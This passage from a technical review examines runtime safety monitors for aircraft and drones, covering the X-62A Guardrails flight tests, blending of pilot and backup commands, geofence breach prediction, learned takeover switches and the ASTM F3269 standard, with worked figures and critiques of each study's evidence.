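where *α* is zero at zero and grows with *h*. (The earlier rule used *α*(*h*) = *γh*.) Commands that always satisfy this inequality keep the aircraft inside the limit.

Height above the floor does not meet the condition. The load factor changes the pitch angle, which in turn changes the rate of climb, so a command does not immediately affect how fast the aircraft loses height. Commands are also limited, and in a steep dive just above the floor, no load factor up to 4 g will prevent a violation. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes more generally that an arbitrary safety function may fail the condition, especially when the inputs are bounded.

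Guardrails avoids the problem by simulating a backup controller. On the X-62A, the backup is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, in whichever direction is shorter. The turn takes the aircraft away from the geofence, and holding altitude keeps it between the altitude floor and ceiling. The designers tuned the turn using simulation and pilots' comments on how it felt.

In a level turn at speed *V* and bank angle *φ*, the wings must produce a load factor of 1/cos *φ*, and the turn radius is

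*R* = *V*²/(*g* · tan *φ*).

At 200 m/s and 60° of bank, the turn radius is 40,000/(9.81 × 1.732) m, or about 2.35 km. The table covers other bank angles at the same speed.

| Bank | Load factor | Turn radius | Time for 180° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30° | 1.15 g | 7.1 km | 111 s |
| 45° | 1.41 g | 4.1 km | 64 s |
| 60° | 2.00 g | 2.35 km | 37 s |
| 75° | 3.86 g | 1.1 km | 17 s |

An aircraft flying straight at the fence needs the full turn radius, *R*, to turn parallel to it, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the bank. If the backup uses a 60° bank, it must begin about 12 seconds before the aircraft would reach the fence. It can begin later if the aircraft is converging with the fence at 30°, because the turn then needs only *R*(1 − cos 30°), or about 315 m. The 4 g load-factor clamp also rules out any level turn banked more steeply than about 75.5°.

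At each update, the monitor starts from the aircraft's current state and simulates the backup turn over a fixed horizon *T*. It records the smallest value of *h* along the simulated path and checks that the turn is complete by the end. In symbols,

*h*ᵢ(*x*) = min{ *h*_b at time *T*, the smallest *h* between now and *T* },

where *x* is the current state and *h*_b is positive once the turn is complete. If *h*ᵢ is positive, the backup would succeed. The states where *h*ᵢ is zero or more make up the safe set. Nobody has to write down its boundary, because the monitor tests the one state that matters at that moment.

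The end condition covers the time after the simulation stops. An aircraft that has turned round and is flying level away from a straight fence can continue indefinitely without crossing that fence.

As with the descending vehicle, a weaker backup makes the safe set smaller. An aircraft 2 km from the fence and flying straight at it could avoid it with a 75° bank, but if the backup uses 60°, the monitor classifies that state as unsafe.

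### Blending two commands

Guardrails does not switch to the backup turn at a threshold but mixes the two commands:

*k* = (1 − *λ*) · desired + *λ* · backup, with *λ* = exp(−*β* · max(0, *h*ᵢ)).

When *λ* is close to 0, the pilot's command passes almost unchanged, and when it is 1, the backup has full control. The constant *β* sets how quickly control shifts. For example, with *β* = 1 and a predicted margin of 0.5 (on the common scale), *λ* is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. If the pilot commands 3 g and the backup commands 1.2 g, the combined command is 0.39 × 3 + 0.61 × 1.2, or about 1.9 g.

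| Predicted margin | *λ* if *β* = 1 | Command | *λ* if *β* = 4 | Command |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.05 | 2.9 g | 0.00 | 3.0 g |
| 1 | 0.37 | 2.3 g | 0.02 | 3.0 g |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.9 g | 0.14 | 2.8 g |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.4 g | 0.67 | 1.8 g |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.2 g | 1.00 | 1.2 g |

(These values illustrate the formula and are not the settings from the flights.)

The safety proof assumes that the aircraft moves as the model predicts. When the predicted margin reaches zero, *λ* is 1 and the aircraft follows only the backup. The safe set contains only states from which the backup keeps the aircraft within its limits, so the aircraft cannot leave the set, whatever the pilot's input.

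The formula for *λ* uses the aircraft's state but not the pilot's command, so Guardrails doesn't sort actions into permitted and forbidden ones. If the margin is 0.5 because the floor is close, and the pilot pulls 3 g to climb away, the formula reduces the pull to 1.9 g, just as it would if the pilot were pulling towards the ceiling. This may matter little in practice, because the aircraft still climbs, the predicted margin grows and control soon returns to the pilot.

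The same *λ* also applies to both commands, load factor and roll rate. A pilot flying close to the geofence therefore has less authority over pitch as well as roll, even midway between floor and ceiling. A separate *λ* for each command would avoid this, but the proof relies on the complete backup command taking over at the boundary.

The blending rule comes from earlier work on drones. Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, ran it on a 10-gram microcontroller aboard a racing drone flying at more than 100 km/h, again with a human pilot. They found that the backup should move the drone away from the boundary rather than stop there, because an earlier version tended to get stuck near the boundary when the model was wrong or a disturbance was large.

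The blending formula explains why. Suppose a pilot pushes toward the altitude floor by commanding 0.2 g. If the backup commands 1.2 g, the mixture equals the 1 g needed for level flight when *λ* is 0.8, so the aircraft can settle some distance above the floor while the pilot's command still has a weight of one fifth. If the backup commands exactly 1 g, the mixture reaches 1 g only when *λ* is 1, which happens at the edge of the safe set.

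### What happened in the air

In the load-factor test, the pilot pulled hard on the stick and requested far more than 4 g, but Guardrails never passed on a command above 4 g. This limit was intended partly to avoid triggering the X-62A's own safety trips.

The aircraft started the altitude test just under 21,000 ft. The pilot tried to climb through the ceiling, then to descend through the floor. The altitude stayed between the two limits throughout. *λ* remained below 1, so the pilot always had some control. When the pilot pitched down from the ceiling about 100 seconds into the test, *λ* fell quickly to zero.

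The geofence test began with the aircraft heading straight for the boundary. After about 25 seconds, the monitor's commands clearly diverged from the pilot's, and the aircraft banked until it was flying parallel to the fence. For about the next 25 seconds, the pilot commanded an aggressive roll towards the fence, but *λ* was close to 1 and the aircraft hardly rolled. The pilot therefore had almost no authority at the fence, unlike at the altitude limits.

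In another test, the pilot flew at the fence with the nose about five degrees down, to reach the fence and the floor at about the same time. Guardrails banked the aircraft to about 60° and commanded between 1 and 3 g, which turned it away from the fence and stopped the descent. The pilot took over about 40 seconds after the monitor began to intervene, and the test ended there. Singletary and colleagues give no reason for the takeover, which may have been the planned end of the test.

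The last tests added the load-factor limits. In one, Guardrails banked the aircraft to 75° alongside the fence and held it there while the pilot tried to roll the other way. Guardrails returned control when the pilot chose to fly away. The pilot then banked 75° in the opposite direction, turned back towards the fence with the nose dropping, and reached the floor just as the monitor intervened again. The pilot pulled hard to climb, and Guardrails allowed the pull but capped it at 4 g.

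That cap could be a serious restriction in a steep bank. At 75°, a load factor of 4 g supplies only 4 × cos 75°, or about 1.04 g, of vertical lift. Almost all of that lift is needed to support the aircraft's weight, so very little is left to stop a descent until the wings are closer to level. The aircraft stayed above the floor in this test, but the example shows that individually reasonable limits can leave few options when combined. The final test repeated the attacks on all three limits for ten minutes, and the aircraft never crossed the fence or the floor.

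### Overshoot, oscillation and early action

The measured load factor exceeded its limits by fractions of a g in both the dedicated and combined tests. The command stayed within its range, but the real aircraft did not respond with the simple lag used in the model. Many physical systems overshoot a new command before settling. If the overshoot is 5% of the change, a system going from 1 to 4 g briefly reaches 4.15 g.

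Singletary and colleagues suggest two remedies. A designer could clamp the command more tightly, say at 3.8 g, which would always sacrifice some manoeuvrability. Or the designer could treat load factor as a state limit, like altitude, and use a better model of how the aircraft responds. They had chosen the clamp because it made the design much simpler.

The aircraft also bobbed up and down while the pilot pushed against the altitude limits, most clearly for about 50 seconds at the floor. When the aircraft sinks, *λ* rises and the backup pulls up. The climb then lowers *λ*, and the pilot's push takes effect again. The altitude responds late to each change, so the aircraft can overshoot the balance point instead of settling at it.

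A smaller *β* in the exponential formula would reduce the oscillation by giving the backup more control near the limit. But it would also make the monitor act further from the limit, and Guardrails already activated relatively far from the floor. Singletary and colleagues did not change this setting because they gave high priority to the pilot's authority near the boundary. A learned controller's authority does not need the same priority, so the designer of its monitor could accept a different compromise.

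A gentle backup is another source of early action. If an aircraft dives at angle *θ* and pulls out with a constant load factor *n*, wings level and at constant speed, it loses a height of

(*V*²/*g*) · ln[(*n* − cos *θ*)/(*n* − 1)].

Pulling out of a 30° dive at 200 m/s takes about 180 m of altitude at 4 g, 510 m at 2 g and 2,090 m at 1.2 g. The band between floor and ceiling was only 1,220 m deep. Singletary and colleagues suggest adjusting the backup manoeuvre and the blending function to make the monitor intervene later. They also want the bank angle to depend on the distance to the fence, so that the turn starts more gradually.

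The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some tests. Guardrails did not control airspeed, which tight turns and steep climbs reduce. Further limits on pitch and on angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, might prevent these losses.

### What "100% success" covers

Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate on the 14 test points and write that Guardrails satisfied the prescribed constraints in all tests. That is true of the altitude limits and the geofence but not strictly of load factor, as they acknowledge when they discuss "minor safety violations". An error of a fraction of a g probably matters little when the limit is 4 g and the airframe can take much more, but the same kind of error could be serious at a structural limit or a hard floor.

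The number of tests is also small. If the test points were independent trials with the same chance of failure, 14 successes out of 14 would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of up to 19%. This figure is only a rough guide, because the test points were not independent and the pilot was deliberately making the tests hard. Ten minutes of trying to exceed the limits probably reveals more about missed unsafe actions than ten minutes of ordinary flying.

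The attacks provide almost no evidence about false alarms or nuisance activations, because the pilot was trying to provoke an intervention every time. To estimate those rates, pilots would have to fly ordinary missions near the limits and record when the monitor interfered unnecessarily. The early activation near the floor suggests that pilots would object to some interventions. Singletary is co-founder and chief executive of 3Laws, which turns this research into commercial safety software, so an evaluation by another team would be more convincing.

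How well the results carry over to a learned controller is uncertain. The safety argument assumes little about the source of the commands, which is encouraging. But a pilot who feels the aircraft bobbing at the altitude floor can stop commanding a descent, whereas a controller trained without the monitor might continue for as long as its policy favours a lower altitude. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, reports that in April 2026 the Air Force tested a third-party autonomous agent on the X-62A, along with "enhanced safety rules" meant to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users. The announcement gives no results and does not identify the rules as Guardrails.

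### A simplified aircraft

The model used to simulate the backup turn treats the aircraft as a point, assumes zero angle of attack and zero sideslip, and represents roll rate and load factor as simple lags. It omits wind and changes in airspeed. Singletary and colleagues argue that engineers routinely design flight controls with simplified models, and that similar methods have worked with cruder models on drones and legged robots. They also state that the safety assurances depend on the model.

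The model omits wind. At 200 m/s and 60° of bank, the aircraft takes about 18.5 seconds to turn through 90°. In that time, a 20 m/s wind blowing towards the fence would carry it about 370 m further than the model predicts, so a turn that seemed to clear the fence by 200 m would cross it. The model also assumes zero angle of attack, so it does not include stall. A wing's maximum lift is proportional to the square of its speed, so an aircraft that has lost a third of its speed has less than half the lift available. Its real turn may be wider than the simulated one, or it may not hold altitude.

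A monitor can allow for such errors by simulating a range of outcomes. *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs* (Llanes, Abate and Coogan, 2022) calculated a box containing every state the aircraft could reach under the backup, given any disturbance up to a fixed size, and required the whole box to end inside a known safe region. The method was tested on two quadrotors moving in a vertical plane, with a conventional controller directing both to the same spot. The monitor kept them apart, calculating the box in under 5 milliseconds and running 100 times a second. As with the robust shields, a larger allowance for error makes the monitor more restrictive. Sensor errors need a separate allowance, and *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends the backup method to cases where the monitor has only an estimate of the state.

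### The nearest safe command

Most monitors based on control barrier functions don't blend. They use the filtering described earlier, with the inequality for *h* as the constraint. The optimisation problem is called a quadratic program:

minimise |*u* − desired|² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*).

Unlike the blend, this filter does not change a command that is already safe. If the floor requires at least 1.4 g and the pilot asks for 3 g, the filter passes 3 g, whereas the blend would have reduced it to 1.9 g.

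In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) used a control barrier function filter on simulated aircraft under a conventional flight controller. The filter steered them clear of other aircraft and a geofence at the same time. Its optimisation did not limit acceleration or roll rate, and they acknowledge that clamping the output afterwards would lose the formal guarantee. Instead, they tuned the controllers to keep the commands reasonable in the simulations.

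Combining the quadratic program with a simulated backup restores the guarantee but takes much more computation. In *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025) explain that the monitor must then calculate how the whole simulated path would change with each variable in the starting state. For a model with *n* variables, this means integrating *n* + *n*² equations. The F-16 model has eight variables, so the number rises from 8 to 72. The program also needs a constraint for every sampled instant of the turn. They add that certification rules may exclude a monitor that solves a large optimisation problem in flight.

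The evidence on smoothness is mixed. On a simulated pendulum, Singletary and colleagues found that blending was about ten times faster to evaluate than the optimisation, and that under aggressive settings the optimisation oscillated near the boundary while the blend did not. Blending also slowed movement along a boundary, where the backup has most of the control. van Wijk and colleagues simulated a simple vehicle whose controller accelerated towards a wall while the backup braked, and found that the blend oscillated but the optimisation did not. The bobbing at the F-16's altitude limits resembles this second case, since the pilot and backup push in opposite directions.

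van Wijk and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Guardrails, propose keeping the blend but choosing *λ* differently. At each moment, their monitor uses the smallest *λ* for which the mixed command satisfies the safety inequalities, and a direct formula gives the answer without an optimisation routine. A pilot pulling away from the floor could then get the full 3 g, because *λ* can be zero whenever the desired command is already safe. In the simulated wall example, this removed the oscillation and matched the quadratic program's behaviour with far less computation. They also tried it on a simulated fixed-wing aircraft approaching a geofence.

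## When to take over from a drone's controller: geofences and recovery switches

Guardrails simulated its backup turn in still air. For a small drone flying at 15 m/s, the prediction needs to account for wind, because a 5 m/s gust changes the drone's speed over the ground by a third. GPS errors and the drone's imperfect response to commands add to the uncertainty, which grows with every second of prediction.

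A monitor that takes over early interrupts flights that would have ended well, while one that waits may leave the backup too little room to recover. The designer sets this timing with the prediction horizon (how far ahead the monitor calculates) and the switching threshold (the level of predicted danger that triggers a takeover). The studies below chose these values by calculation, by trial and error in a simulator, or by statistical prediction. Most of them supervised a conventional controller, and none measured how an operator responded.

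### Forecasting a breach from flight data

In *Predictive Runtime Monitoring for Linear Stochastic Systems and Applications to Geofence Enforcement*, Yoon, Chou and colleagues built a geofence monitor from a recorded 2017 flight of a Talon drone. A conventional Pixhawk autopilot flew the drone.

Their model starts from simple physics. Every 0.4 seconds, it calculates the next position from the current position, speed and acceleration. The drone never ends up exactly there, and its errors tend to persist, because a wind that pushed it off course in one step will probably do so again in the next. Yoon and colleagues therefore used linear regression to predict each error from the errors just before it. One of their example equations, for position in a single direction, is

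*e*(next) = 0.57 · *e*(now) + 0.39 · *e*(previous) + *w*,

where *w* is random noise. If the last two errors were 0.4 m and then 0.5 m, the model predicts an error of about 0.44 m. The spread of *w* comes from whatever the regression fails to explain. The full model does this for three positions and three speeds, using the last four errors of each. Wind, GPS error and missing aerodynamics all enter through these terms, so the drone does not need a wind sensor.

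The monitor calculates whether some sequence of accelerations within the drone's limits would put the drone inside the fence *N* steps from now with probability at least *θ*. Yoon and colleagues call a state that passes this test viable. They chose a test that does not require predicting the autopilot's behaviour because autopilots may be proprietary or too complex to analyse in flight, and they note that it would also work with a learned controller.

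For a drone flying straight at a fence, the test is approximately

*d* − *vT* + ½*aT*² ≥ *M*,

where *d* is the distance to the fence, *v* the speed, *T* the horizon in seconds and *a* the greatest available acceleration. *M* is an allowance for noise, large enough that the accumulated error stays within ±*M* with probability *θ*. In the full calculation, the first step uses the acceleration that the controller is proposing, and only the later steps are free. The monitor can therefore reject an action that would make the next state unrecoverable. For one straight fence, the calculation needs only multiplication and addition.

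The table applies this formula to a drone flying at an invented speed of 15 m/s, with *θ* = 99% and the study's acceleration limit of 2 m/s². The allowance uses only the position errors from the equation above, taking 0.13 m as the standard deviation of *w*.

| Horizon | Distance needed without noise | Allowance for noise | Alarm if closer than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 s | 26 m | 2 m | 28 m |
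| 4 s | 44 m | 4 m | 48 m |
| 8 s | 56 m | 11 m | 67 m |
| 12 s | 36 m | 18 m | 54 m |

The drone needs about 56 m to stop, so monitors with horizons of 2 or 4 seconds would raise the alarm too late. The 12-second monitor is also late because it checks only where the drone could be at the end of the 12 seconds, so it misses a drone that crosses the fence and returns before then. Yoon and colleagues avoid this problem by running a separate monitor for every horizon from 1 to 30 steps, or 0.4 to 12 seconds.

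Longer horizons also cause more false alarms, because the allowance grows from 2 m to 18 m. A controller that always begins full braking 60 m from the fence would stop in time in calm air, but the 8-second monitor would raise an alarm on every approach. Lowering *θ* shrinks the allowance, but the monitor then misses more flights that a gust carries over the fence. The monitor can also report the highest *θ* that the drone still satisfies, so an operator can see the risk rising instead of getting a sudden alarm.

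### What the geofence results measure

Yoon and colleagues fitted the model to 800 seconds of the flight and tested it on the remaining 48 minutes or so. They drew 250 random straight fences across the recorded track and compared the monitors' alarms with the crossings. The monitors missed fewer than 1% of the violations and had a false-positive rate below 0.3%.

These are good results, but if the 0.3% refers to individual checks, a monitor that checks every 0.4 seconds could raise up to 27 false alarms an hour.

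The test was also easier than real service. The training and test data came from the same flight, with an average wind of about 3 m/s, and the fences were imaginary, so the autopilot flew through them without turning to avoid them. A controller that turns away from a fence late would produce more of the close approaches in which a cautious monitor gives a false alarm.

A viability alarm also comes very late for an operator because, apart from the noise allowance, the monitor raises it only when full braking is just barely sufficient. At 15 m/s, the drone travels another 45 m while an operator takes three seconds to react. An automatic backup could act on the alarm if it can deliver the full 2 m/s², but for a human backup the test would have to include the reaction time.

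Changes in payload, wear and wind also affect the prediction, because they alter the errors that the model has learned. Yoon and colleagues fitted the model to nearly 2,000 data points in less than 0.1 seconds, so a drone could refit it during flight, but they kept the model fixed in their tests.

### Pricing a needless parachute

How much a takeover disrupts the mission depends on what the backup does. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) simulated a six-rotor drone whose recovery system turns off the rotors and opens a parachute. This ends the mission, because control cannot return to the autopilot.

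In this study the autopilot was a conventional path-following controller, and reinforcement learning trained the switch. At each step the switch chooses to continue or to deploy, and receives one of three rewards:

- 0 while the drone stays inside the geofence
- −*α* for deploying the parachute
- −1 for leaving the geofence

The designer sets the risk threshold for deploying the parachute by choosing *α*, the penalty for deploying it. Leaving the fence has a penalty of 1, so continuing has an expected penalty equal to *p*, the probability of leaving. At the last moment when the parachute would still keep the drone inside, the best policy therefore deploys it if *p* is greater than *α*. With *α* = 0.2, the policy deploys at any risk above 20%, and right at that threshold it accepts four needless parachute landings for every escape it prevents. Before that last moment, it can wait for more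 information.

The hand-designed baseline deploys whenever the drone comes within a fixed distance *δ* of the fence. This rule is easy to check, but it responds the same way to a drone flying along the fence and one flying straight at it. If *δ* is large enough for a drone flying straight at the fence, the baseline also ends many flights along the fence unnecessarily.

The learned switch uses nine numbers: the drone's distance to the fence and its speed, each in three directions, the horizontal wind in two, and a flag that records whether the parachute is open. It computes one weighted sum of these numbers for "continue" and another for "deploy", using learned weights, and picks the option with the higher total. Lazarus and colleagues rejected neural networks because they are hard to verify. However, a weighted sum can only approximate a stopping distance, because it cannot square the speed.

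Reinforcement learning normally explores by choosing random actions, but here a single random parachute deployment ends the mission. If 1% of choices are random and half of those deploy the parachute, a flight of 1,000 steps has a 99% chance of ending early. The early switches deployed the parachute in every episode and never learned the value of completing a mission. Lazarus and colleagues solved this by first learning weights from flights under the fixed-distance rule, then continuing the training from there.

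Each simulated flight had a random wind field, strong enough that the drone left the fence in about a quarter of flights without a monitor. A perfect switch would therefore deploy in about a quarter of flights and let none escape. A switch that deployed early in a randomly chosen quarter of flights would still let about 19% of all flights escape. Across the settings of *α* and *δ* tested, the learned switch consistently kept more flights inside the fence than the fixed-distance rule did at the same rate of deployment.

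This result is encouraging, but the fixed-distance rule is a weak baseline. It uses neither speed nor wind, and a hand-written rule based on stopping distance might have closed much of the gap. All the flights also followed one simple mission with four waypoints.

The parachute model is a more serious limitation, because its drag acts only on vertical motion and so leaves out sideways drift in wind. If a drone comes down from 60 m at 5 m/s, a 5 m/s wind can carry it 60 m sideways, possibly over the fence that the parachute was meant to keep it inside. A switch trained without this drift may learn to deploy the parachute too late.

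### Keeping the untrusted controller in use

Most backups can hand control back, so a designer can try to maximise the time the main controller is in control. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) treated this as an optimisation problem in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*. Their trusted and untrusted controllers were all hand-written, and again only the switch was learned.

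Miller and colleagues begin with a flaw in a common design, in which the monitor simulates the untrusted controller for a fixed time and switches to the backup if the simulation ends in a violation. The monitor should test the backup instead. The vehicle from the first section, descending at 20 m/s, needs 30 m to stop, but a one-second simulation of its descent predicts no violation until it is 20 m above the floor, when the backup can no longer save it. A longer simulation helps in this case, but they show that for any fixed horizon, some systems can no longer be saved by the time the simulation predicts a violation.

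The standard remedy is to switch at the edge of the recoverable set, the states from which the particular backup controller will keep the vehicle safe indefinitely. This is safe but can be needlessly strict. Suppose a drone is about to enter a short gap between two buildings, where the backup would brake, hover and be blown into a wall. The untrusted controller would fly safely out of the far end, but a monitor based on the recoverable set would never let the drone enter.

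Miller and colleagues instead gave their switch a reward of 1 for each step under the untrusted controller and a large penalty for any violation. They calculated how large the penalty must be. Future rewards count for less by a factor *γ* per step, so the most the switch can ever earn is 1/(1 − *γ*). A violation at a late step also counts for less, so the penalty must be scaled up to compensate:

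penalty = −1 / [*γⁿ*(1 − *γ*)].

Here *n* is the number of possible states. They prove that with this penalty the best switch is also safe, if a safe switch exists.

This proof doesn't cover the trained switch, however. With *γ* = 0.995 and a million states, the penalty would have more than 2,000 digits. Miller and colleagues therefore replaced *n* with the length of a training episode, usually 400 steps, which gives a penalty of about 1,500. The theorem also applies only to the best possible switch, and training a neural network finds a good one at best. The researchers chose their final networks from those that had caused no violation in evaluation, so the evidence for safety comes from testing.

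The table shows how much of the time each type of monitor left the untrusted controller in charge, averaged over 100 simulated runs per scenario. The reachability monitor calculates all the states the vehicle might reach and switches if any is unsafe. In every scenario, one or more vehicles follow a leader without hitting it.

| Scenario | Learned switch | Reachability monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
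| Car following in a straight line | 65.3% | 19.5% |
| Following through turns | 56.6% | 7.4% |
| Following through turns, with an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% |
| Aircraft among buildings and terrain | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| Four followers, with an obstacle | 46.8% | 53.8% |

The learned switch performed clearly better in three scenarios and worse in two. Miller and colleagues take the worse results as a sign that training had found a safe switch but not the best one. Neither monitor allowed a violation in these runs. If the runs are independent, 100 runs without a violation are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3% at 95% confidence.

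In a separate set of single runs, some of the successes were narrow. When following through turns, the vehicle came within about 0.09 seconds of a collision with the learned switch, compared with at least 0.15 seconds with the reachability monitor. In the aircraft scenario, the learned switch kept the wider margin. The reachability monitor also failed badly in one car-following run. This is puzzling because Miller and colleagues had calculated the recoverable set for that scenario, and switching at its edge should have prevented a violation if the car started inside it.

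The learned switch was faster, taking between 3 and 7 milliseconds per decision. The reachability monitor took nearly 200 milliseconds for the aircraft and 876 for the four followers. Both times are too slow for a vehicle that needs ten decisions a second.

High utilisation can also be the wrong goal, because if the backup does the job well, limiting its use has no benefit. Miller and colleagues trained a second set of switches with a reward for staying near the intended position behind the leader. In the car-following scenario, the new switch used the untrusted controller only 5.6% of the time, yet the car stayed slightly closer to the leader on average than with the switch that used it 65.3% of the time.

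### Several backups in place of one

The 2020 and 2023 studies both used a learned switch to decide when to take over. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tried to gain the same freedom in timing with proofs. They worked with a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. In the hardware tests, its main controller was a network trained to imitate another controller, not trained by reinforcement learning.

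Jäger and colleagues' first idea is to use different recoverable sets for different path curvatures. A backup can recover from a larger error on a straight path than on a tight bend, so a single set for all paths has to be small enough for the worst one. They divide the possible curvatures into narrow ranges and calculate a recoverable set for each range before the robot runs. As the robot moves, the monitor estimates the curvature of the path ahead and looks up the matching sets. If a left bend and then a right bend are coming, the robot's state must lie in the sets for both.

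The second idea is to use several backups, each with its own sets. The monitor predicts the state a proposed action will lead to and permits the action if at least one backup can recover from that state. Each additional backup can enlarge the region where the robot is allowed, bringing it closer to the region allowed by Yoon and colleagues' viability test. That test accepts a state if some possible sequence of controls can recover from it.

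Jäger and colleagues also use hysteresis when giving control back. The backup must bring the robot some way inside a smaller region around the path, where they have proved that errors shrink, before the main controller resumes.

They report that the robot stayed within its limit when they injected faults, and that the monitor worked with the imitation-trained controller on the real robot. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands. Most of the hard calculation happens beforehand, so the proofs do not slow the robot down the way they did with the reachability monitor.

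Jäger and colleagues still had to tune the prediction horizon by experiment. In a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, predicting one control step ahead was enough. A real robot has delays and motions that the equations leave out, so they used a more realistic simulator to find the horizon the robot needed, then checked the result on the hardware. The proof also covers only the range of curvatures considered beforehand, and a two-dimensional path error is much simpler than the state of a drone in wind.

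### Warnings from the controller's own estimates

When nobody can write down the safe set, a monitor can try to learn the early signs of failure from past runs. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) did this in *SMARLA*. The controller it monitored was trained by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. A neural network estimates the total future reward, or Q-value, of each available action, and the controller takes the action with the highest value.

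SMARLA monitors these estimates rather than the raw sensor data. It divides each Q-value by a fixed bucket size and rounds up. With a bucket size of 5, Q-values of −42, −38 and −45 become −8, −7 and −9. It groups all states with the same rounded values into one abstract state, assuming that the controller treats them alike.

The monitor records whether the current run has visited each abstract state. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, uses this record to estimate the probability that the run will end in a violation. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained the forest on 2,200 runs for each of two standard test problems. In Cart-Pole, the controller balances a pole on a moving cart, and a violation occurs if the cart leaves its track. In Mountain-Car, a weak car rocks back and forth to climb a hill, and a violation occurs if the car crosses the left-hand border.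 About one training run in ten contained a violation.

They then tested three alarm rules based on the average of the trees' estimates and a 95% confidence interval around it. The table gives results for 1,000 new runs of each problem, with warning times in simulation steps.

| Alarm when this exceeds 50% | False alarms, Cart-Pole | False alarms, Mountain-Car | Average warning, Cart-Pole | Average warning, Mountain-Car | Shortest warning, Cart-Pole | Shortest warning, Mountain-Car |
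| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top of the interval | 11 | 2 | 104 | 74 | 67 | 57 |
| Average estimate | 2 | 1 | 96 | 63 | 46 | 32 |
| Bottom of the interval | 0 | 1 | 83 | 51 | 8 | 19 |

With the most cautious rule, SMARLA predicted all 99 violations in Cart-Pole and all 132 in Mountain-Car. The least cautious rule removed the false alarms in Cart-Pole but cut the shortest warning from 67 steps to 8. Zolfagharian and colleagues prefer the cautious rule because it added few false alarms and gave more time to prevent damage.

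A step in the standard Cart-Pole simulation lasts 0.02 seconds, so 104 steps are about two seconds. That is plenty of time for an automatic backup to act, but an operator would barely have begun to work out what was wrong.

The test problems also make early prediction easier than it would be in flight. Neither simulation has wind or other random disturbances once a run has started, and the controller always responds to the same state in the same way, so the outcome the monitor has to predict is already fixed at the first step. In flight, the outcome may also depend on gusts that occur after the prediction is made.

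Violations were also common in the test. On Cart-Pole, the cautious rule gave 99 correct alarms and 11 false ones, so 90% were correct. If only one run in 10,000 were unsafe and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, the rule would give about 120 false alarms for each correct one.

### What a statistical predictor gives up

A proven limit holds for any controller, because the proof concerns the vehicle and its backup. SMARLA's results apply only to runs that resemble its training data. If engineers retrain the controller, its Q-values change, so they have to collect new runs and retrain the monitor. The switch that Lazarus and colleagues trained has a similar weakness, because it learned from one autopilot in one distribution of winds.

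The monitor also depends on the controller's Q-values. If the controller wrongly rates an unfamiliar situation as promising, the monitor uses the same mistaken estimate and may miss the failures that the controller does not predict. The run may also enter an abstract state that never occurred in training, for which the monitor has no entry. Zolfagharian and colleagues acknowledge this second risk and used a large set of training states to reduce it.

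The confidence interval does not protect against either problem, because it measures only how precisely the trees' average is known. It narrows as the designer adds trees, even if they all learned from the same incomplete data.

Zolfagharian (2024), in the thesis *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, adds a highway-driving problem and describes SMARLA's limits in more detail. SMARLA requires a controller with a fixed set of discrete actions and a Q-value for each. Many flight controllers choose from a continuous range of roll rates or load factors, so SMARLA would need modification to work with them. The thesis also notes a practical advantage: engineers can train the monitor on runs they have already collected while testing the controller.

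A statistical predictor can still be useful alongside a proven limit. It may detect that a flight is going wrong long before the drone reaches the edge of its safe set, while there is time to slow down or alert the operator. If it misses a warning, the flight may lose some comfort or mission time, but the proven limit still triggers the backup. If the predictor is the only monitor, a missed warning can lead to the loss of the drone.

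### What ASTM F3269 asks of a monitor

F3269, from the standards organisation ASTM International, is a standard practice for this kind of design. The first version, from 2017, covered unmanned aircraft. The 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems in general and added the term "run-time assurance" to its title.

The practice concerns aircraft with a complex function, meaning software, such as a learned controller, that the developer cannot assure by the usual methods. It allows such a function if a monitor and one or more recovery functions keep the aircraft within defined limits. The developer must assure the monitor and recovery functions to a level that matches the hazard. The monitor must act early enough for the recovery to succeed despite delays in sensing, switching and the aircraft's response. The practice does not prescribe one prediction horizon or switching threshold for every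 aircraft.

These demands are easier to meet with some of the switches above than with others. Yoon and colleagues' test for a straight fence is a short calculation, and Lazarus and colleagues' switch has 18 weights that an engineer can inspect. Miller and colleagues' switches are neural networks with 500,000 to 2.1 million parameters. A network that large is a complex function, so a developer who used it as the monitor would have the original assurance problem again.

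F3269 is a voluntary standard, and following it does not give a developer approval to fly. The developer can cite it in an application, but the aviation authority decides whether to accept it as a means of compliance and what further evidence the particular aircraft needs.

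## Learned controllers under a monitor in simulation: safety gained and performance lost

Most of the switches in the previous section supervised conventional controllers. The studies below all ran in simulation and used controllers trained with reinforcement learning.

In the master's thesis *Evaluating Runtime Monitoring for Reinforcement Learning-Based Flight Control* (Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University), Zubyk (2026) used a monitor to enforce formal design constraints on learned controllers that flew between waypoints. Zubyk examined how the monitor affected safety compliance, mission success rate and computing overhead in nominal and disturbed conditions, and described the results as trade-offs between autonomous performance and assurance.

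Compliance and mission success need separate measures because a monitor can improve one while worsening the other. For instance, Fulton and Platzer's monitored car never crashed but usually lost the car it was following.

A monitor can impose four different costs:

- lost task performance, such as a missed waypoint or a slower response
- time under the backup, which may or may not harm the task
- computing delay before each command reaches the actuators
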